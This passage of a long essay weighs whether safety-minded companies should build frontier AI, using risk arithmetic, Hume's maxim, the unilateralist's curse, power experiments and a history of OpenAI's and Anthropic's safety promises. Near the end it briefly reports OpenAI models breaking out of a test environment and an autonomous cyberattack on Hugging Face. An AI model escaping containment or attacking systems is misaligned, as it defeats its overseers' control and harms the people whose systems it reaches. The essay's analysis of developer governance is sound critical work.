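| Rivals learn nothing from it (*r* = 0) | 28.5% | 1.5 points lower |
| Its chance of winning is small (*s* = 0.1) | 29.7% | 0.3 points lower |
| Haste does twice the harm (*a* = 6 points) | 30.1% | 0.1 points higher |
| It has misjudged its own safety (*c* = 28%) | 31.0% | 1.0 point higher |

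In the last row, the developer's influence has cut its rivals' risk from 30 per cent to 28. The developer estimated its own risk at 15 per cent, but it is also 28, which is high enough to make its participation harmful. With the other numbers fixed, the break-even point is about 24.7 per cent, so the developer does good by joining only if it is more than five points safer than its rivals would have been without it. The case therefore depends on accurate self-assessment, and the company that estimates *c* usually estimates *r* and *a* as well. Founders with investors to satisfy have reason to guess favourably on all three, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

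The value of *q* assumes the first premise. Without the new entrant, there might have been some chance that the leading developers would agree to hold off until the risk was down to 10 per cent, the figure in Carlsmith's example, and its entry might ruin that chance. If the chance was one in ten, the risk without the developer was 28 per cent, and most of the benefit of its entry disappears. If the chance was about one in seven, all of the benefit disappears. A defender needs to believe only that joining does little to make restraint fail, not that restraint is likely to fail in every circumstance, which is why the argument about self-fulfilling expectations matters so much. A developer that used its position to make an agreement more likely would add to the benefit of joining.

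A 27.1 per cent risk is dreadful even when the calculation favours the developer. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks it has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of today's companies to try.

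A developer also can't use this arithmetic to decide when to stop. If *q* rises to 70 per cent and *c* to 55, with everything else unchanged, joining still lowers the risk by exactly 2.9 points, from 70 per cent to 67.1. A developer that only compared itself with its rivals would carry on even as its tests showed both becoming steadily more dangerous. Anthropic used reasoning of this kind when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. The company warned, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

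Defenders of this case recognise a point at which they would stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, told 80,000 Hours that he would want no further part in the work if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider what a pause might achieve politically, and he doesn't think anyone can draw that line in advance. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

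## Why good intentions cannot be assumed in advance

The argument for letting a careful developer build dangerous AI relies on that developer to estimate its own risk and decide when to stop. The usual objection is that there are no good actors to trust with this, which could mean any of four things. It could mean that we should design institutions as if developers were selfish, whether or not they are. It could mean that outsiders can't tell a sincere developer from an insincere one, or that the people who end up building dangerous AI are the ones who underestimated the danger. Or it could mean that power and competition will change whoever builds it, however good they were at the start. Each of these claims could be true even if every developer has good motives today, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

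### A maxim for people who design institutions

The claim about design is the oldest. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the philosopher Hume adopts earlier political writers' maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim except private interest. Otherwise, he says, people can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which gives them no security. According to the National Constitution Center, Alexander Hamilton took the phrase directly from this essay. James Madison built on the same idea in Federalist No. 51 (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the legal means and personal motives to resist the others, and observed that if men were angels, no government would be necessary.

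Hume endorses the political maxim that every man must be supposed a knave, though he finds it strange that it should be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He explains this by how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains someone who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Since assemblies decide by majority, a selfish majority is enough to make the whole body act as if nobody in it cared about the public. People in a company racing its rivals also approve of each other's efforts to win.

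A designer can follow the maxim while believing that nearly everyone is honest. Suppose nine developers in ten are honest, checks cost 1 unit per developer, and an unchecked knave does 100 units of damage. The expected damage without checks is then 10 units per developer, compared with a cost of 1 unit for checks that always work. Such checks are worth having as long as more than one developer in a hundred is a knave.

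Hume judges a constitution by whether it divides power skilfully enough that each body's separate interest coincides with the public's. His main example is the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have taken over the rest of the state. He thinks it held back because seizing power would have gone against the interest of most of its members, partly because the Crown had so many offices to give them. A frontier developer does badly on this test. Employees who own shares get richer when the company does, so their private interests mostly match the company's. They would also die in a catastrophe, but that loss is uncertain and would fall on everyone, while the gains from their shares go to them personally.

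Hume's maxim is advice for someone who can design a constitution, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two developers when there are few checks on either. Someone who wants the more careful developer to win can accept all of Hume's argument and treat it as a reason to ask for laws as well, which is roughly Karnofsky's position.

### Telling a sincere developer from an insincere one

A developer that fears catastrophe and one that only wants to seem afraid both publish warnings, hire safety researchers and ask for regulation. In September 2026, Elon Musk joined other AI executives in urging the industry to put safety first. At the time, the journalist Legum (2026) called the remedies Amodei had just proposed "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

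A month later the blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responded to the more cynical versions of this suspicion. Some people say companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism. The most popular theory is that companies want the government to ban their smaller competitors. Alexander points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

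His other evidence is historical. In October 2013, Amodei debated Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The record of that debate runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate.

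Old warnings are better evidence of sincerity than new ones because opportunists had little reason to give them at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. In 2026, 90 per cent of sincere leaders and 80 per cent of opportunists might warn of catastrophe, so a warning raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent. In 2013, perhaps 20 per cent of sincere people in the same position would have spent time debating the risk, but only 1 per cent of future opportunists, so a record of having done so raises the chance from 50 to 95 per cent.

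Outsiders can sometimes identify a sincere person, but not whenever they need to. Most employees and successors have no record of worrying about AI from before it was an asset, and anyone entering the field today knows that a history of such worry helps them.

Even where it works, the method settles at most one of the four conditions for a good actor, the one about motive, and it may not fully settle that, since a person can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and also want to be the one who controls it. Good motives are no evidence of ability, and Alexander's own account of OpenAI shows why they are weak evidence that an organisation is free to stop. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. As Hedley remembers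 it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. Amodei led a faction that put safety first, but it usually lost to Brockman's, so Amodei's sincerity was a poor reason to rely on OpenAI at the time.

Amodei's consistency since 2013 is some evidence that his beliefs will last, but it is much weaker evidence about a company whose thousands of other employees have their own reasons for working there.

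### Who ends up building

Even if every developer wants only what is best for everyone, the wrong people could still end up building dangerous AI, because those who judge a project too dangerous don't start it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, so harmful acts happen too often. They compare this "unilateralist's curse" to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

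Suppose *N* developers each estimate *V*, the true value of building a certain AI system now, counting everyone's benefits and losses. Each estimate has a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and a developer builds if its estimate is above zero. If *V* is −1, measured in standard errors (the typical size of these errors), the system does harm, and a developer builds it only if it overestimates *V* by more than one standard error. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, a single developer has a 16 per cent chance of building and an 84 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that five independent developers all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one builds. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82 per cent. In general, it is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is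 no greater than *x*.

No developer in this example is greedy or even biased, and each gets the answer right about five times in six. The trouble comes from letting any one of them decide for all.

Real developers' errors are correlated because the developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests. The table shows how much this matters when *V* = −1. In the middle column, half the variance of each developer's error comes from a source they all share, so any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

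| Developers able to build | Chance at least one builds: independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because developers tend to be wrong together. If their errors are identical, ten developers are no more dangerous than one. This assumes that the shared error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If ambition and investors push every estimate up by one standard error, each developer has an even chance of going ahead, and at least one of five independent developers does so 97 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats optimism bias as a separate problem because it would mislead a lone developer too. Frontier AI developers probably face both problems.

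Developers could counter the curse by pooling their judgements. If the five with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would build the harmful system only 1.3 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would approve it about 3 per cent of the time. If their errors were half shared, acting on the average would go wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of scientists deciding together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

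A developer that can't consult the others can still correct for the curse. It should ask how far it would trust its estimate if every other developer had assessed the same project and declined, and it should require a more favourable estimate when there are more possible builders. In one version of the model, where the average project has a value of zero and true values vary as much as the errors do, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard errors when there are two agents, or 1 standard error when there are four.

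One of the paper's historical cases closely resembles the argument that somebody will build AGI anyway. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

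It is less clear how well the mathematics fits frontier developers. The model assumes that an act has the same value whoever performs it, and defenders of careful developers deny this. A founder who thinks AGI is dangerous but expects her company to build it more safely than a rival would is estimating the difference between her company's risk and the rival's. The curse applies to that estimate too, because of the people who could start such a company, those with the highest opinion of their own care are likely to be the ones who do. In the break-even calculation for joining the race, an overestimate of this kind was enough to turn a benefit into a harm.

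The potential developers who matter include not only the handful at the frontier but also people who could have founded a company and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. So if today's frontier developers all agree that AGI can be built safely enough, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

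Self-selection also happens when people leave. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and gives about an 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. These are anecdotes, and the sorting is far from perfect, since Amodei is alarmed and still runs a frontier developer. But whenever someone leaves because the work frightens them, the average opinion among those who remain becomes a little more favourable to continuing.

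The curse also limits what "somebody will build it" can justify. In the example with ten groups able to build the system, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will, even though the project is harmful. It can be very likely that somebody will build it even when nearly every group able to do so thinks it would be a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes its title from the objection that acting alone has done the world more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do no good. They suggest that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independence so strongly that the curse pushed them closer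 to the right amount of it.

This is a reasonable defence of whistleblowers and heretics, but it is much less reassuring about acts that nobody can undo. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI system that escapes control is more like the rabbits than the leaked papers, because the damage is harder to undo.

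### What power does to people

A sincere, well-chosen developer might still change once it succeeds. This is hard to study in real careers, because power may make people behave badly, or people who behave badly may seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided how to divide money with followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could gain 50 more, but the follower would lose 60, reducing their combined total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had an additional option that gave the leader 150 extra points and left followers with 180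 fewer. The researchers estimated that leaders with one follower and no additional option made a selfish choice 39 per cent of the time. This rose to about 60 per cent with either more followers or the additional option, and to 78 per cent with both.

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader ought to do, and only 3 per cent picked the selfish choice. Then 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers after the fifth decision and the additional option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice beforehand, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same never made that choice in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 per cent of those whose power grew. Leaders who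 scored high on a questionnaire about honesty behaved better at the start, but this did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

These striking results reflect more than power alone. In the second study, leaders who gained followers imposed the same total loss on three people instead of one, so each victim lost a third as much, and people may find it easier to inflict small harms on several others. The additional option also tripled what a leader could gain, so the study measured temptation too. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) used a similar game to separate two parts of power, the number of followers and the freedom to choose payouts. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, while greater freedom over the payouts enabled leaders to serve themselves. A frontier developer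 has a great deal of both, since its risks fall on billions of people and its possible gains grow as its models improve.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on who holds the power. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, studied moral identity, roughly how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a lab experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and those with a weak one less alert. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that honesty was no protection, though the two teams measured different traits and only one gave its leaders more power partway through.

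*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) casts doubt on whether power itself is the main cause of dishonesty among powerful people. Across five studies with 1,366 participants, a dominant personality predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did. In one study, 179 European employees reported the total of five virtual dice throws, which the researchers had fixed at 12. A total of 14 or more qualified them for better-paid work, and 35 per cent claimed to have reached it. Employees with senior jobs lied more often, but once the researchers took dominance into account, seniority no longer had a statistically significant effect. In another study, students randomly assigned to be managers were slightly less inclined to excuse wrongdoing than those assigned to be assistants.

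Kim and Guinote suspect that dominant people are more likely to rise to senior positions. If so, temperament as well as optimism affects who leads AI development, and a developer could get worse over the years as different people reached the top, even if no individual became corrupt. But the differences in dominance were small (3.50 for senior employees and 3.18 for the rest, on a seven-point scale), and a link between personality and lying among employees in general is weak evidence about any particular founder.

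All these results are hard to apply to companies. Most of the participants in the power games were students who decided anonymously and for modest sums, an average of about $59 per leader in the longer of the two Swiss experiments. A chief executive has a reputation to lose and is watched by lawyers, journalists and colleagues. This scrutiny could make the executive behave better than the students, or worse if Hume is right that a person's own party will approve of whatever helps it. The wrongdoing also differs, because the students knowingly took money from others, whereas a developer is more likely to accept a danger and persuade itself that the danger is smaller than it is or that the benefits justify it.

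The games also leave out competition, the pressure frontier developers mention most. None of the leaders had a rival who would take the money if they declined it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition alone led teams to cut their precautions, so a developer could become less safe as the race tightened even if power did not change its leaders.

### The cost of presuming the worst

Following Hume's maxim could lead some people to behave worse. The economist Bruno Frey argued in the 1990s that a constitution written for knaves drives out civic virtue, because people who would have behaved well for their own reasons see less point in doing so when the rules treat them as cheats.

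*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment on how people respond to being controlled. One participant, the principal, benefits from the work of another, the agent. Before the agent decides how much to do, the principal can impose a minimum. If agents were purely selfish, a minimum could only help the principal, but most agents responded to it by doing less. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports that most principals imposed no minimum and got more work on average than those who did. But principals' earnings did not fall steadily as control increased. A low minimum could lose the agent's goodwill while guaranteeing little work, whereas a high enough one could guarantee more work than it lost.

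This well-known finding has held up only partly. When other researchers repeated the experiment three times with 364 students, using the low and medium minimums, they mostly found small hidden costs. A further experiment reproduced the effect when the two parties had made an informal agreement, but not when the minimum bound both of them. A rule that applies equally to every frontier developer is much more like a minimum that binds both parties than like an employer singling out one worker for suspicion.

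In the earlier calculation, checks at 1 unit per developer prevented an expected loss of 10. For resentment to cancel that benefit, each honest developer would have to respond to the checks by doing 10 units of damage, a tenth of what an unchecked knave does. It is hard to believe that a developer whose honesty was worth much to begin with would do this, especially one who had asked for the checks. Amodei did so in September when he proposed, in Legum's summary, that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

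Frey's worry matters more inside a company, because inspectors depend on staff to volunteer bad news, and staff who feel accused may answer only the questions they are asked. This is a reason to design checks so that employees risk little by being candid. It doesn't weaken the case for having checks, or the argument from selection, which doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

Selection is therefore the strongest of the four claims, although its exact probabilities apply only to the model. The design maxim also holds as advice about institutions, but it implies nothing about any particular developer. The claim that nobody can tell sincere developers from insincere ones is too strong, since old records sometimes show whether an individual is sincere, but it holds for most of the people on whom a company's conduct depends. The experiments do not establish that power corrupts everyone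 who holds it, but given their results, a founder's good character is a poor guarantee of what the company will do ten years later, when a fortune is at stake and a rival is close behind.

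## What became of the promises of developers founded on safety

Some of the promises AI companies made about safety are now more than ten years old, so readers can compare what the founders said with what their companies later did.

### A new company each time

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded four years earlier to build AGI. The founders made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes and setting up an ethics board to oversee the work. Google never said who sat on that board. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would prevent a single corporation from controlling AGI, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

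The purchase worried some people enough to start a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. The two men and several others had announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, with no shareholders to satisfy. Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left and started Safe Superintelligence. He said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to keep it free of commercial pressure. By November 2025 he was saying publicly that he might change this plan, partly because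 he saw value in letting people get used to powerful AI gradually.

Most of these founders knew the previous company from the inside, so their distrust of it was fairly well informed, though founders also have other reasons for wanting their own company. But the earlier developer carried on every time, so each new company increased the number of developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, an extra team can make disaster more likely.

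### OpenAI from its charter to its restructuring

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. On paper this is one of the strongest promises any frontier developer has made, because keeping it means giving up the race to AGI. However, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough that Parekh described a two-horse race, and OpenAI had not offered to stop competing. It hasn't clearly broken the promise, because it never has to concede that the conditions hold.

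By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It created a subsidiary that could pay investors a return, capped at a hundred times their stake for the earliest ones. The non-profit's board kept control, with a duty to the mission. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

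The reversal of Altman's dismissal may not have been a defeat for safety, though people often describe it as one. WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. The directors' reasons matter less for judging whether a developer will keep its promises than what happened after they acted. They had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but employees and an investor reversed the decision in under a week. A board that acted on safety grounds would face employees with the same financial stake in the company.

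Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company has since ordered many times that amount.

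The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and never to mention the promise, or else lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the shares came to about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. This episode casts more doubt on the rest of OpenAI's record than any other, because outsiders learn how a developer behaves largely from people who have left it. If most of them had signed, a clean reputation would have been very weak evidence of good conduct.

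In December 2024 OpenAI proposed taking the business out of the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal power over charities. That October it restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and holds about 26 per cent of the shares. Investors no longer face a cap on their returns. This arrangement is weaker than what OpenAI promised in 2015 but stronger than what it proposed in 2024, and the attorneys general probably brought about much of the improvement.

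### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's founders had seen the early part of this history and tried to avoid repeating it. The company is a public benefit corporation too, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can appoint a majority of the directors. The trust's members own no shares, so they gain nothing from a higher share price. Critics doubt how much this restrains the company. They ask whether the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive, given an agreement with investors that Anthropic had not published. They also complain that one of those directors, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had no visible history of concern about catastrophic risk. The trust has since gained some power. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in April 2026 the company formally required regular briefings of the trust and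 let it ask for outside review of the company's risk reports.

The oldest complaint about Anthropic concerns how fast it advances AI. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after his dealings with Amodei that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, so that others would determine how fast the frontier moved. Anthropic's early conduct was consistent with this. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. The first versions it sold were weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and it has released several such models since.

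Some employees have answered that holding back was a priority at the time, never a commitment. Anthropic's 2023 statements partly support them, since the company promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and to try not to hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that a company has more influence at the frontier. He seems to have changed his mind, which is respectable. But that does not answer the narrower complaint that he let investors and recruits go on believing in the earlier plan.

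Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also barred former employees from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. Anthropic did not address these terms until Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote about them publicly in July 2024, about two months after the scandal at OpenAI. A co-founder said the wording had been ambiguous, but former employees replied that it had been explicit. Anthropic now rules out any clause that would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists.

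Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have made large developers write safety plans and let the state act against them before a disaster. Anthropic asked for amendments to weaken this early enforcement and drop a proposed new agency. After getting many of the changes it wanted, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. A year later the company supported SB 53, which became law and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Amodei says that this was politically perilous for Anthropic and that it had argued for a stronger version. However, SB 53 mostly requires disclosures that Anthropic was already making, so supporting it demanded less of the company than wholehearted support for SB 1047 would have.

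Critics also say that Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without drawing attention to it. The policy's change log records most of what they object to. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current one. In May 2025 it decided that its current security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic says the relevant dangers come mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly affect the risk. That may well be right, and the company had also added new thresholds in other updates, but it can't expect outsiders to assume the best when it relaxed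 the standard about a week before having to meet it.

### The end of the pause commitment

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped what the company had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes other removals. Anthropic no longer promises security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It no longer commits to arguing affirmatively that the risks are acceptable once AI can do the work of a junior researcher. It also removed references to cyber operations without explanation.

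Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that pausing alone would hand the lead to careless developers. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Every framework in which a developer judges its own models has this weakness, and stronger promises make it worse.

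How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for some time, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was firm. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

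Anthropic replaced it with three things. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. And it has made some promises that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it will delay its most capable systems until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic is rarely in that position. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too, but its policy now says only that it "would strongly consider" doing so, a commitment too weak to be easily broken.

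Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer a company that admits this to one that leaves the promise in place and uses the footnote. The old policy also gave the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they also see drawbacks. A real pause would have shown the world that a leading developer was frightened, and a report of unacceptable risk will not have the same effect if the company carries on. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework and may now weaken their own commitments as well.

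Anthropic's change to its pause commitment probably left outsiders better informed but less protected. The commitment was weaker than people relying on it thought, which is useful to know. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it has said in writing that it may not be free to stop.

### Refusals, delays and a resignation

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War to allow the use of Claude for any lawful purpose. The company would not lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every firm that sells to the military. The refusal looks like a costly signal, meaning an act that a developer indifferent to safety would be unlikely to perform because of what it costs. It is good evidence that the company can say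 no to a powerful customer, but weaker evidence that it would stop building AI, since the dispute was about how the government could use an existing model.

Anthropic's other large sacrifice that spring, delaying the release of its Mythos-class models, bears more directly on catastrophic risk. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the company had the first of these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the preview version was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws,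 though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploits, so the four-month delay gave defenders a limited head start.

This restraint concerned cyberattacks, a subject Anthropic had just dropped from its policy. The company held back a valuable model though no written rule required it to. A defender can reasonably take this as a sign of good motives, since people who only wanted to comply would have released the model. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they can't rely on the next one going the same way.

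The attack on Hugging Face came in July, after some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. At the end of that month, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ over whether a team is still responsible for the risks as a whole, and outsiders have no way to settle that.

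OpenAI also paused some work in early August, as its critics had been asking it to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that it had halted some internal work on a coming model, Astra, and delayed its wider release after finding it far better at cybersecurity tasks. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described this as a pause in some training. The interruption was short, as OpenAI had announced an improved Astra by November. Still, a company without Anthropic's reputation had paused work over a danger named in its own framework, though it did so after an accident.

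When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it of gambling with people's lives. His charge concerned the risk of the whole undertaking. It did not imply that Anthropic had hidden an incident, falsified a test or broken its own policy, so his departure is not evidence of those things. It was still an accusation against Anthropic. But when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei said that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), points out in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Coxon disavowed this account almost immediately. Outsiders can infer little from a single resignation about how dangerous the work is, since thousands of Coxon's colleagues stayed. Amodei's misdescription is a small matter compared with that danger,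 but it is relevant because Anthropic's case rests partly on candour.

### Two lists of nine

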